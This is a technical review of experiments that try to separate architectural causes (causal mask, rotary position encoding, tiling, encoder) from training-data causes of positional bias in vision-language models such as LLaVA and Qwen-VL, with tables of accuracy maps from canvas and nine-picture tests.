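# Experiments that separate architectural from training-data causes of positional bias in vision-language models

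## How an image becomes a sequence, and why location might matter

A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. It shows positional bias when moving an object within the image, with nothing else changed, systematically changes its answers. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, set nine pictures in a three-by-three grid and asked several models whether any of them matched a caption. LLaVA-v1.6, an open model from 2024, was right between 66 and 78 per cent of the time, depending only on which cell held the matching picture. For Qwen2.5-VL, from 2025, the range was 80 to 84 per cent.

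Researchers have looked for the cause of positional bias in both the architecture and the training data. The architecture could produce it because the model feeds image patches to a language model row by row, and each patch can draw only on earlier ones. The training data could also be responsible, since photographers tend to centre their subjects and caption writers have habits of their own.

### From pixels to visual tokens

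LLaVA is a family of open models that began in 2023. By the standards of late 2026 its early members are old and weak, but they are simple, and many of the experiments on positional bias use them or close relatives. They have three parts: a vision encoder that turns image patches into vectors, a projector that converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, and a decoder, which is the language model itself. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, gives the first two steps as

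Z = g(X), H = W · Z

where X is the image, g the encoder, W a matrix of learned weights and H the resulting list of visual tokens, one vector per patch. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the single matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the image size to 336 by 336 pixels. They named the result LLaVA-1.5. Its encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, and its decoder is the chat model Vicuna.

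This encoder splits the image into patches 14 pixels wide. A 336-pixel side holds 24 of them, so the image becomes a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. Inside the encoder, every patch can attend to every other, so the output vector for a patch of sky may already carry information about the boat below it. Any effect of token order in the decoder therefore acts on vectors that already mix information from different patches.

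The decoder takes a sequence and not a grid. LLaVA lays the visual tokens out in raster order, left to right and then top to bottom. Counting from zero,

index = 24 × row + column

The top-left patch has index 0, the top-right 23, the first patch of the second row 24, and the bottom-right 575. Two patches side by side are one step apart in the sequence, while two patches one above the other are 24 steps apart. If the question follows directly after the image, its first token has index 576, so the top-left patch lies 576 steps before it and the bottom-right patch just one. (Some text usually precedes the image as well, but that shifts every index equally and leaves the distances alone.)

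### The causal mask

Tokens exchange information through attention. Each token produces a query, a key and a value vector. The model scores each token's query against the keys, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the value vectors. In the decoder, a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, the model adds 0 to the score of token i against token j when j ≤ i, and minus infinity when j > i, which makes the weight zero. The encoder adds 0 to every score.

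For an image of only three by three patches, the mask looks like this (a filled square marks permitted attention, with keys 0 to 8 from left to right):

| Token | Place in the image | Can attend to | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | top left | 0 | ■□□□□□□□□ |
| 1 | top middle | 0, 1 | ■■□□□□□□□ |
| 2 | top right | 0, 1, 2 | ■■■□□□□□□ |
| 3 | middle left | 0, 1, 2, 3 | ■■■■□□□□□ |
| 4 | centre | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | ■■■■■□□□□ |
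| 5 | middle right | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | ■■■■■■□□□ |
| 6 | bottom left | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | ■■■■■■■□□ |
| 7 | bottom middle | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | ■■■■■■■■□ |
| 8 | bottom right | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | ■■■■■■■■■ |

The centre patch can attend to the row above it and the patch to its left, but not to the patch to its right or anything below. In the full-sized grid, the top-left token can attend only to itself, while the bottom-right token can attend to all 576. The words of the question come after the image and can attend to every visual token, so only the patches differ in how much of the image they can attend to.

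### Rotary position encoding

Without a mask or any position encoding, shuffling the tokens that go into attention only reorders the outputs in the same way. Token order can therefore affect an answer only through the mask and the position encoding, together with how the model has learned to use them.

Most current language models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed for text. The method splits a query or key of d numbers into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then turns the i-th arrow through an angle m × θᵢ, where m is the token's position number and θᵢ = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d). The score of a query at position m against a key at position n, leaving out a constant scaling factor, becomes

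score = Σᵢ |qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos(φᵢ + (n − m) θᵢ)

with φᵢ the angle between the two arrows before any turning. The position numbers enter only through the difference n − m. The fastest pair turns one radian per token and the slowest roughly a ten-thousandth of that. Across 576 visual tokens the fastest goes round more than ninety times, while the slowest moves by a few degrees.

Su and colleagues derived an upper bound on the size of the score under RoPE, and this bound tends to shrink as tokens move apart. The score itself doesn't have to shrink with the bound, so the result doesn't establish the common claim that RoPE makes attention fall with distance. The intuition behind that claim is easy to follow if the arrows start out aligned. Every cosine then equals one at distance zero, and as the distance grows the pairs drift out of step and partly cancel.

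Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes attention peak at exactly that distance. They also proved that for random (standard Gaussian) queries and keys, the expected attention score is zero at every distance. In Gemma 7B, a Google language model, they found attention heads that use the fast pairs to pick out the immediately preceding token.

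Real queries and keys, however, are not random. Li and Zhang (2025), in *ID-Align*, showed that once queries and keys have non-zero averages, the expected score can rise or fall with distance, depending on those averages. They then took query–key pairs from language models processing Wikipedia text and increased the distance between the query and key in each pair, keeping both fixed. The average score fell. *HoPE* (2024) instead reports a U-shape over the whole range, with a decline at short range. Researchers have therefore measured a tendency for the score to decline with distance in some trained models, but this need not hold for all trained weights. The strength of the tendency may well differ between models. Li and Zhang note that Qwen models are less sensitive to position numbers than Vicuna because they use 10,000,000 in the formula for θᵢ, where Vicuna uses 10,000.

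Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the claim to images in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*. They summed the attention from the question's tokens to each visual token in a LLaVA-style model, and found that it weakened from the lower right of the image towards the upper left. They concluded that objects far from the question in the sequence get too little attention, which leads to errors. Zhu and colleagues dispute this. Accuracy in their models did not correlate well with token distance, and they attribute the problem to the causal mask.

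The rotation depends on a token's position number, whereas the mask ordinarily follows its sequence index, which is its actual place in the input. The two usually match, but a programmer can set the position numbers separately, which makes the dispute testable.

### Tiles, thumbnails and row-and-column numbers

Many models depart from the simple picture in one of two ways, and each changes what "far from the question" means.

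The first is tiling, which handles larger images without retraining the encoder. Liu and colleagues cut an image into tiles of the size the encoder expects, encoded each tile separately, and merged the results into one large grid. They also attached a shrunken copy of the whole image, the thumbnail, for overall context. LLaVA-NeXT, also called LLaVA-v1.6, does much the same with up to five groups of 576 tokens, or 2,880 in all, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026).

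In the arrangement that Li and Zhang analyse, the thumbnail comes first. For a square image enlarged to 672 by 672 pixels, the thumbnail has indices 0 to 575 and the detailed grid has indices 576 to 2,879, not counting the marker tokens that some models insert at the end of each row. An object in the top-left corner appears near index 0 and again near 576, and one in the bottom-right corner appears near 575 and again near 2,879, so neither has a single distance from the question. Tiling also splits any object that crosses the seam between two tiles, and the encoder relates all parts of the image to one another only in the thumbnail.

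The second departure is to number tokens by row and column. Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model from Alibaba, introduced this scheme, which *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. Each token gets three position numbers, for time, height and width. All the tokens of one image share a time number, and their height and width numbers come from the grid. A text token has the same number for all three. The model divides the pairs of dimensions in the query and key vectors among the three axes and rotates each pair according to its axis's number. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the later Qwen3-VL interleaves the axes so that each has both fast- and slow-rotating pairs.

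*Beyond Sequential Distance* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which text after an image starts one above the largest number used so far. If a 24-by-24 grid is numbered from zero in both height and width, the question starts at 24. The top-left patch is then 24 away in height and 24 in width, instead of 576 steps back. The bottom-left patch is 1 away in height but still 24 in width. Under raster numbering, those two patches differed by 552 steps, while left and right barely differed. Now horizontal position affects distance as much as vertical position does.

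Row-and-column numbers therefore do not make the encoding neutral about location. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, proved that no single set of numbers can be neutral about location and still record the layout of the image. The rotation between two patches follows from the rotation of each relative to the same word. If every patch has the same rotation relative to the word, every pair of patches also has the same rotation between them, and the encoding no longer distinguishes above from below.

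Models still differ in how they number image positions. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists models that number the raster sequence consecutively, models that increase the numbers more slowly across an image, and several versions of the three-number scheme.

### Candidate causes and the maps they predict

An accuracy map is a grid showing how often a model is right when the object is in each cell. Six candidate causes would each affect this map. The predictions for the encoder, framing and captions are inferred from how people take and describe photographs, not measured.

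| Candidate cause | How it would act | Predicted accuracy map |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Its vectors describe the edges of the image less well than the middle. | Accuracy is better near the centre, whatever order the tokens then take. |
| Token order | The decoder makes better use of some stretches of the sequence than of others. | Accuracy varies in horizontal bands, which turn upside down if the order does. |
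| Position numbers | Attention falls with distance from the question. | Accuracy is better near the bottom, or near the bottom right with row-and-column numbers. |
| Causal mask | Early tokens gain influence through the layers but lack the context of later ones. | Accuracy is better near the top if the gain dominates, and near the bottom if the lack does. |
| Framing statistics | The model has seen most kinds of object mainly in the middle of photographs. | Accuracy is better near the centre, except for objects that photographs usually show elsewhere, such as aeroplanes. |
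| Habits in captions and answers | Captions dwell on the main subject, and some models answer "yes" too readily. | Accuracy is better near the centre from the caption habit, while a uniform "yes" habit shifts every cell alike. |

Several of these causes would produce the same map. A bright centre is equally consistent with the encoder, the photographs and the captions, and a bright lower edge with the position numbers and the mask. Researchers are therefore interested in interventions, such as when Xing and colleagues trained a model with its visual tokens in reverse order.

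The mask is the hardest candidate to pin to a direction. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed networks made only of attention layers. With a causal mask and no position encoding, they proved, the influence on every token converges on the first token of the sequence as layers accumulate, because an early token acts both directly and through all the tokens in between. RoPE pulls the other way. Under simplifying assumptions, the influence of a token x steps back after t layers scales as

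C(t + x, x) × e^(−c x² θ²)

where C(t + x, x), the number of ways to choose x items from t + x, grows with distance and depth, θ is the slowest rotation rate and c is a positive constant. The second factor shrinks with distance, so the peak may fall near the question, far from it or somewhere between. Zhu and colleagues have a different mechanism in mind: the mask cuts early visual tokens off from the rest of the image, so that they arrive at the question with less context. On that account the top rows should suffer. How much they suffer depends on how much context the encoder has already mixed in.

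A model's tendency to answer "yes" can also be mistaken for better recognition. Liu and colleagues, in the LLaVA-1.5 paper, traced this tendency in the original LLaVA to a lack of yes-or-no questions in its training data. If the right answer in a test is always "yes", the accuracy map shows only the yes-rate, the share of questions answered "yes", so a cell where the model agrees more readily looks the same as one where it recognises objects better.

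Architecture and data also interact. Wu and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on sequences in which the useful item always came first or last. Networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned only to favour the first position. With RoPE, they learned both preferences and did worse when the useful item was in the middle. That dip did not appear when the training data had no positional bias. The architecture therefore limited which biases the networks could learn from the data. The two causes are also hard to separate in an image encoder, where a weakness at the edges could come from its design or from training on photographs with centred subjects.

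## What each manipulation changes and what it leaves fixed

In LLaVA-1.5, moving a cup from the top-left corner of an image to the bottom right also changes the cup's sequence index, its position numbers and how much of the image its visual tokens can attend to. The training photographs may also have shown cups in one corner more often than in the other. An accuracy map shows only the combined effect of these differences.

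Two papers drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence. *CIVET* (2025) mapped accuracy on single objects in a nine-by-nine grid, found the same positional weakness in two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT, and suggested that the projector's training data might be responsible. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models described the item on the left first in 97 per cent of cases. It attributed this to the architecture because the bias persisted after fine-tuning in Arabic, which is read from right to left. Neither paper varied the token order or the training photographs. The Arabic result is evidence against reading direction as the cause, but the fine-tuning left the effects of earlier training in place.

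### An additive model

Suppose an object lies at image location x and its visual tokens have index s. A simple model of accuracy is

log-odds of a right answer = object + encoder(x) + order(s) + frequency(x)

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a right answer, so 50 per cent corresponds to 0 and 75 per cent to about 1.1. The object term is how easy the object is to recognise anywhere. The encoder term is how well the encoder's vectors describe what lies at x. The order term includes everything the decoder does differently with different parts of the sequence, whether through the mask or the position numbers. The frequency term is the effect of how often training images showed objects at x. It probably peaks in the middle, since *HiddenObjects* (2026) found that object centres cluster there in COCO, VOC and ImageNet, three widely used image collections. (The model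 assumes a test that also asks about absent objects, so that a high yes-rate does not pass for accuracy.)

The encoder gets a term in x and not in s because, with full attention, the order in which patches enter it makes no difference as long as each keeps its position embedding. Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, trained a standard vision transformer with six different patch orders and got about 37.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet every time. Order did matter in models with restricted attention. For example, a spiral order lowered Transformer-XL's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points.

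The encoder term reflects training as well as architecture. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) compared encoders trained on images alone with encoders trained on image–text pairs and concluded that training on pairs creates or amplifies the bias.

In an ordinary LLaVA model, x determines s. Each cell of the accuracy map is therefore a single measurement that depends on three unknown terms, even after the object term is known. Any amount could be subtracted from the encoder term and added to the order term without changing the map.

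Comparing the same object at two locations removes the object term but leaves the other three mixed together:

[encoder(x₂) − encoder(x₁)] + [order(s₂) − order(s₁)] + [frequency(x₂) − frequency(x₁)]

If the object stays at x and only its index changes, the encoder and frequency terms also cancel, leaving order(s₂) − order(s₁).

### The manipulations compared

| Manipulation | What changes | What stays fixed | Terms that vary |
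|---|---|---|---|
| Paste an object at different places | Location, and with it index, position number, visible context and training frequency | Object, size, background, token order | Encoder, order and frequency together |
| Flip the image | The same, for every object at once; each object also becomes its mirror image | Distances between objects, token order | All three, plus the object term if orientation matters |
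| Rotate the image | The same; objects also lie on their side or upside down | Distances between objects, token order | All three, plus the object term |
| Shift the image | The same, usually by a small amount; patch borders also cut the object differently | Orientation, layout away from the edges, token order | All three |
| Reorder tokens at test time | Index, position number, visible context | Pixels, encoder output, weights, training images | Order |
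| Train with another token order | Index, position number, visible context, and the weights learned with them | Training images, and encoder output if the encoder is frozen | Order, including what the decoder learns about it |
| Change position numbers | Distances used by the rotary encoding | Index, mask, encoder output, weights | Part of order |
| Change the mask | Which tokens each token can attend to | Index, position numbers, encoder output, weights | Part of order |
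| Change the training images | Framing statistics, and the weights learned from them | Architecture, token order | Frequency, and encoder if it is trained too |

Moving pixels changes an object's location, but each location keeps the same index. Only changes made after the encoder alter which index a location gets, and only changes to the training data vary the framing statistics.

This limits even a careful paste test. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) places one object image of fixed size in different cells of a grid, so identity, scale and background stay the same. When the model tested is only an encoder, no decoder can affect the result. In a full vision-language model, the same design would not separate the order term from the other two.

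Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* that actually flipping an image changes three things at once: the content of the patches, the encoder's position code for each patch, and the order and position numbers in the decoder. They changed these separately in recent Qwen and InternVL models. One of their edits mirrors the position code inside the encoder, so the encoder treats each patch as if it lay in the mirrored column, while the patch's index stays the same.

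The effect of shuffling also depends on when it happens. Shuffling image patches before the encoder gives each patch a new position encoding and new neighbours, which changes the encoder's output. Shuffling the visual tokens after the projector changes their order but leaves each vector intact. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) tested both and found that performance stayed largely the same only when the shuffle came after the projector.

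Even then, a token's vector may still carry information about its original location. According to *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), the encoders in Gemma 3 and MiniCPM-V 4.5 add a position embedding to every patch, so even a uniform image produces different tokens at different locations. The encoder in Qwen2.5-VL uses only rotary encoding, which acts on queries and keys.

An object's tokens occupy many positions in the sequence, so it has no single index. The tokens of an object four patches wide and four high span 76 places from first to last. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the encoder spreads information about the order of objects into neighbouring background tokens. Reordering only the object's own tokens would therefore leave some of that information where it was.

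An experimenter can control where objects appear in the training images from the start of training, as *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (2026) does for small encoders. Fine-tuning a finished model takes less compute. *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) does this with objects spread evenly over 81 cells. If accuracy becomes uniform across positions after such training, then balanced data can remove the bias. This doesn't show that unbalanced data caused the bias, since a model could also learn to compensate for a weakness in its architecture.

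One effect of framing statistics might be detectable without retraining. Photographs tend to show aeroplanes high up and sofas low down, so the frequency term should differ between them. If the encoder and order terms are the same for every object, subtracting the top-to-bottom gap for sofas from the gap for aeroplanes cancels them. A remaining difference would point to the training data.

### Why a distance effect should be vertical

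In raster order, the top and bottom halves of an image differ much more in mean index than the left and right halves do. In a 24-by-24 grid, columns 0 to 11 average 5.5 and columns 12 to 23 average 17.5, so the left and right halves differ by 12. The rows have the same averages, but moving down one row adds 24 to the index, so the top and bottom halves differ by 24 × 12 = 288.

If only distance from the question matters, and each step closer adds the same small amount to the log-odds of a correct answer, the vertical gap should be 24 times the horizontal one. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time in the top half and 80 per cent in the bottom half has a vertical gap of 0.54 in log-odds, so its left–right gap should be about 0.02, or 0.4 percentage points. Detecting a gap that small at two standard errors would take about 85,000 independent questions for each half.

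Text after the image does not change this. Chen and colleagues note that visual tokens get farther from the current token as a model writes a longer answer, but the distance grows by the same amount for every patch, so the differences of 12 and 288 remain.

A clear left–right difference is therefore evidence against a pure distance effect. A top–bottom difference is weaker evidence for one, because the frequency term can also vary between the top and bottom of photographs. The comparison also does not separate the effect of position numbers from that of the mask, because in raster order the number of visual tokens a patch can attend to is its index plus one, which gives the same 12 and 288.

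Models with row-and-column numbers are more informative here. On a grid of the same size, the left and right halves differ by 12 in width number and the top and bottom halves differ by 12 in height number, while the causal mask still follows the index. A horizontal effect could therefore come from the position numbers but is unlikely to come from the mask. The effect might still be faint in Qwen2.5-VL, where the width numbers control the slowest-rotating pairs, as Cui and colleagues explain.

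The prediction also assumes that the effect changes gradually with distance. A U-shaped preference, like the one reported in *HoPE*, would still give horizontal bands, with the best accuracy at the top and bottom. But Barbero and colleagues proved that rotary encoding can make attention peak at any distance, so narrower preferences are possible. In a query of 128 numbers with the usual base of 10,000, the tenth pair of numbers completes a full rotation about every 23 tokens, which is close to the length of one row of the grid. A decoder could in principle use that pair to favour certain columns across a few rows, although the favoured columns would shift sideways by about one patch per row.

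### Changing the order at test time and in training

The additive model fails when the decoder learns from the order. In raster order, the central eight-by-eight block of the grid has indices between 200 and 375. A decoder trained on centred photographs may learn that those indices usually hold the subject. The preference is then tied to the index, although it came from the photographs, so the order and frequency terms are no longer separate.

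Changing the order at test time cannot detect this, because the decoder keeps its learned habits. Training with another order lets it form new ones. Suppose a model trained in raster order does better near the bottom of the image, and an experimenter reverses the order of its tokens. The two versions of the experiment then have different predicted outcomes:

| Why the bottom does better | Best half if order is reversed only at test time | Best half if the model is trained in reverse order |
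|---|---|---|
| The decoder's design favours tokens near the question | Top | Top |
| The decoder has learned that late indices usually hold objects | Top | Bottom |
| The encoder or the photographs favour the bottom of the image | Bottom | Bottom |

Running both versions would separate the three explanations, whereas either version alone leaves two of them tied. Xing and colleagues ran the training version.

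However, their decoder, like nearly all decoders, had already been trained on text. Reversing the visual tokens during image training doesn't remove the biases it learned from that text. A result of "top" in both columns could therefore come from the text training data, the mask or the rotary encoding.

Another option is to draw a new random patch order every time the model processes a scene, so that no index can become associated with anything. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025) did this with a language model that answers questions about 3D scenes, and a stable order gave better results than a random one.

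Reversal is also unsuitable for studying a bright centre, because it swaps index s with 575 − s and so moves a central patch only from 275 to 300. Flips, half-turns and reading the grid column by column also leave the centre in place. A spiral order would move it to one end of the sequence.

*Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly shuffled the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 at test time, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks. Under the additive model, this small drop is not evidence against an order effect, because a shuffle only assigns the same indices to different locations. If the objects are spread evenly over the image, the average of order(s) stays exactly the same, however large the differences between indices.

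Individual answers can still change. In *TIVS*, Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) shuffled the tokens of TinyLLaVA, a small model, three times on 192 yes-or-no questions. Mean accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points, while 4.69 per cent of answers changed, which works out to 13 answers corrected and 14 made wrong over the three shuffles. To estimate the order term, an experimenter has to compare accuracy cell by cell under two known orders.

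Cui and colleagues note that if an answer stays the same after one source of position information is edited, the experiment has found no evidence that the model uses that source while the others are intact. The model might still be able to use it if the others were missing.

### When the mask and position numbers conflict

The effects of the mask and the position numbers may not simply add, so removing either one may not remove just its share of the bias.

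In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5 75 four-choice questions about images, with the answer options in all 24 possible orders. They counted the questions on which the model chose the same answer in every order. They could make the position numbers, the mask or both follow the content of the options instead of their displayed order.

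| Position numbers | Mask | Same answer in all 24 orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow displayed order | Follows displayed order | 49% | 39% |
| Follow content | Follows displayed order | 20% | 29% |
| Follow displayed order | Follows content | 27% | 30% |
| Follow content | Follow content | 96% | 32% |

Either change alone made the model more sensitive to order, but making both nearly removed the sensitivity. A likely reason is that the position numbers and mask always agree in training, so changing only one creates a mismatch the model was not trained on. Accuracy also fell in every altered condition. The test used text options rather than image patches, so the results are not direct evidence about accuracy maps. But they suggest caution when an experiment changes only the mask or only the position numbers in a trained model, because worse performance may come from disrupting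 the model and reveal nothing about the original bias.

Training separate models for each combination avoids that conflict. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks this way, including some on data where the useful item was equally likely to appear in any position. They tested the networks on pairs of sequences that had the same contents but the correct item in a different place. The networks trained on the evenly distributed data still favoured early positions, deeper ones more strongly, so in this case the bias arose without biased training data.

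The same design is feasible for a small vision-language model. Xing and colleagues report that training a LLaVA-sized model took about 95 hours on four graphics cards. Crossing two token orders with two sets of training photographs would take four such runs, or about 16 days on the same cards. The encoder would still carry bias from its earlier training unless the experimenter retrained it too.

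## Objects pasted on plain canvases and the accuracy maps they give

A canvas test is the easiest way to look for positional bias, because it needs no training and no access to a model's weights. The experimenter pastes an object at known places on an artificial image, asks the same question each time and counts the correct answers for each cell of the image. The resulting accuracy maps vary widely between tests, even for closely related models.

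### One object in 81 cells

*CIVET* uses 72 artificial objects: squares, circles, triangles and stars in six colours, each with a matte surface, a glossy one or neither. Each object is shown alone, once in each cell of a nine-by-nine grid, which makes 5,832 images. The model picks a property of the object, such as its shape, from a shuffled list of options. The vision-language models tested date from 2024.

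LLaVA-NeXT 13B, whose decoder is Vicuna, named the shape correctly in 97 per cent of the images. It did worst in the top corners, at 83 and 90 per cent, and reached 100 per cent in almost every cell in the lower part of the canvas. The 7B version was also weakest in the top corners. Asked whether the surface was matte or glossy, the 13B model was correct only 64 per cent of the time. Its accuracy peaked at 81 per cent near the centre and fell as low as 45 per cent towards the corners, no better than guessing.

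Both maps come from the same model, with the same weights and token order. Only the question changed, and the best region moved from the bottom of the image to the middle. The additive model's terms for the encoder and the token order must therefore depend on what the vision-language model has to report, not on location alone. Perhaps poor encoding loses a faint highlight but preserves an object's outline, in which case the surface map would mainly reflect the encoder and the shape map would mainly reflect the decoder. *CIVET* has no experiment that could confirm this.

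Molmo starts from the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA-NeXT, but its developers trained the whole model, including the encoder. Its shape map is almost perfect except in the top right corner, so a CLIP encoder followed by a language-model decoder doesn't have to produce weak accuracy in both top corners. Molmo's errors on colour and surface were also concentrated at the top right. Qwen2-VL, which scored 99 per cent on colour, had more of its weakest cells in the bottom row.

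*CIVET* suggests that the projector's training data causes the positional bias, assuming that the projector was the only part of LLaVA-NeXT its developers trained. But *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the encoder of LLaVA-1.6, the same generation of models, as fine-tuned too. If this is right, *CIVET*'s argument about the projector loses its main support.

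Image size also affected the 13B model's shape accuracy. With images 336 pixels wide, which the CLIP encoder can process whole, its accuracy rounded to 100 per cent, meaning at most 29 errors in 5,832 images. At 672 pixels, the size used for the maps, it made roughly 175 errors. Images that large have to be split into tiles for the encoder, so tiling may have caused most of these errors. But the 7B model scored 98 per cent at both sizes, so tiling is unlikely to explain its map.

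*CIVET* also asks models where the object is, and the accuracy map for this question is harder to interpret than the others. The canvas is divided into nine equal blocks, and the correct answer is the name of the object's block, such as "top center". Human annotators agreed with those names only 73 per cent of the time, largely because they used a narrower middle column. A model can also be marked wrong near the edge of a block simply because it places the boundary elsewhere.

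### One matching picture among nine

In *From Bias to Balance*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used the same nine-picture test as *Beyond the Vision Encoder*. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION, a collection of web images, surrounded each with eight random others and moved it through all nine cells, producing 90,000 composite images. The model had to answer "yes" or "no".

The table gives the published cell accuracies averaged by row and column, in per cent. LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-v1.6 here are versions of one design with different decoders. The paper numbers the cells 0 to 8 without stating the direction, so the table is based on the assumption that they run row by row from the top left, as is usual. If the numbers ran down the columns, the row and column means would swap.

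| Model | Top | Middle row | Bottom | Left | Middle column | Right | Lowest and highest cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3, 8B) | 72.5 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 60.9 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 55.2, 77.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (Mistral, 7B) | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 65.9, 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.0, 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 82.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 81.0, 82.6 |

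Both LLaVA models were most accurate in the top row, where LLaVA-NeXT scored almost 14 percentage points higher than in the bottom row. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was slightly more accurate in the bottom row than in the top, and the 32B version's accuracy hardly changed from row to row.

A pure distance effect fits the LLaVA-NeXT row badly. If attention faded with distance from the question, the bottom row should win. A preference for early tokens would explain the top row, but it should make the left column very slightly better than the right and leave the middle column between them. Instead the middle column beat the average of the two sides by 8 points. (Gemma 3 has a horizontal pattern of its own, with its weakest cells in the right-hand column.)

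Zhu and colleagues ran some checks, judged the encoder to be stable, and in this 2025 paper attributed the bias to the position numbers. A year later, in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, they attributed it to the causal mask. Both papers reported the same ranges for LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, so the maps were compatible with either explanation.

### Why the LLaVA maps disagree

LLaVA models do best at the bottom of the image in one test and at the top in the other. Both tests involve the same raster order, so raster order alone can't determine the direction of the bias.

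The decoders are an obvious difference. *CIVET* tested versions built on Vicuna, whereas Zhu and colleagues tested versions built on Mistral and Llama 3. In Wu and colleagues' theory, either the mask or the rotary encoding can dominate, so different trained weights could plausibly reverse a map. Running the Vicuna version on the nine-picture test, or the Mistral version on the coloured shapes, would show whether the decoder is responsible, but neither team did this.

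The tasks also differ in that the star is alone on its canvas, while the matching picture in the composite appears with eight others. If the mask gives early tokens more influence on everything that follows, that advantage should matter most when the image contains several pictures. This is a guess, but there is good evidence that other objects in the image affect accuracy. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, wrote three-digit numbers on a white canvas and asked models from 2023 to read the one labelled "a". With the target fixed at the centre, accuracy fell as they added other numbers at random places.

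Zhang and colleagues then moved the target around the canvas, testing 100 numbers at each location. With nine distractors, Qwen-VL-Chat was almost perfect at most locations, but its accuracy differed by 58 points between its best and worst locations. Most models had trouble on the right, though LLaVA-1.5 did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that text in training images runs from left to right and sits near the middle, so the images contain less text on the right and along the margins. They did not test this by changing the training images.

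Fuyu-8B, one of the models tested, has no separate vision encoder. Its decoder receives the patches directly, so an early patch cannot pick up information from later ones before it enters the decoder. Fuyu's accuracy dropped sharply in the first row of the image. This would be expected if the causal mask deprives early tokens of context and an encoder normally makes up for it. However, Fuyu also differs from the other models in its training data and patch size, and a shortage of context should ease gradually down the image instead of ending after one row.

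Tiling explains the nine-picture maps poorly. LLaVA-NeXT enlarges a square composite to 672 by 672 pixels and cuts it into four tiles. The seams divide the five pictures in the middle row and middle column, splitting the centre one into four pieces, and leave the four corner pictures whole. If the seams did much damage, the corners should have the highest accuracy, but the divided pictures average 66.5 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT and the corners 63.0. For LLaVA-v1.6, the figures are 71.1 and 70.5.

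### Better at the edges than in the middle?

Fan and colleagues found another pattern using V²R-Bench, their benchmark of 428,000 images that vary an object's position, size, orientation and background. They tested 21 models on two tasks, naming an object (usually an animal) and stating which of eight directions an arrow points. For seven of the models, they compared accuracy in the middle of the image with accuracy in the surrounding region, and all seven were more accurate in the surrounding region.

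| Model | Object, middle | Object, surroundings | Arrow, middle | Arrow, surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.83 | 1.89 | 15.33 | 18.02 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 1.94 | 1.95 | 17.94 | 19.99 |
| InternVL | 2.01 | 2.79 | 21.58 | 30.26 |
| Qwen2-VL | 5.78 | 7.02 | 39.36 | 44.08 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 3.72 | 6.58 | 27.19 | 35.88 |

(The figures are percentages. The other two models, VILA and Ovis, fit the same pattern.)

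The object scores are too low to show much about positional bias. No model gets more than about 7 per cent right, and LLaVA-1.6's accuracy differs by only a hundredth of a percentage point between the regions. The images are usable, since a simple classifier working from LLaVA-1.5's encoder output named the object 44 per cent of the time. Either something after the encoder is failing, or the scoring may have rejected reasonable answers, because the prompt only asked the model to identify the object. The arrow results are stronger evidence. InternVL and Llama 3.2 score well above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing, with gaps of almost 9 points between regions.

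These figures should still be read with caution. Elsewhere in the paper, LLaVA-1.5 scores 39.9 per cent on arrows when position varies, which can't be an average of 15 and 18. The two tables presumably use different sets of images.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the weakness is architectural. Fine-tuning a model on part of the benchmark made it better at reading coordinates but no more robust to changes in position. Adding varied images to a general training set helped only a little, which they attribute to having too few images. However, failing to remove a bias with a short round of training does not show whether much longer training on centred photographs created it.

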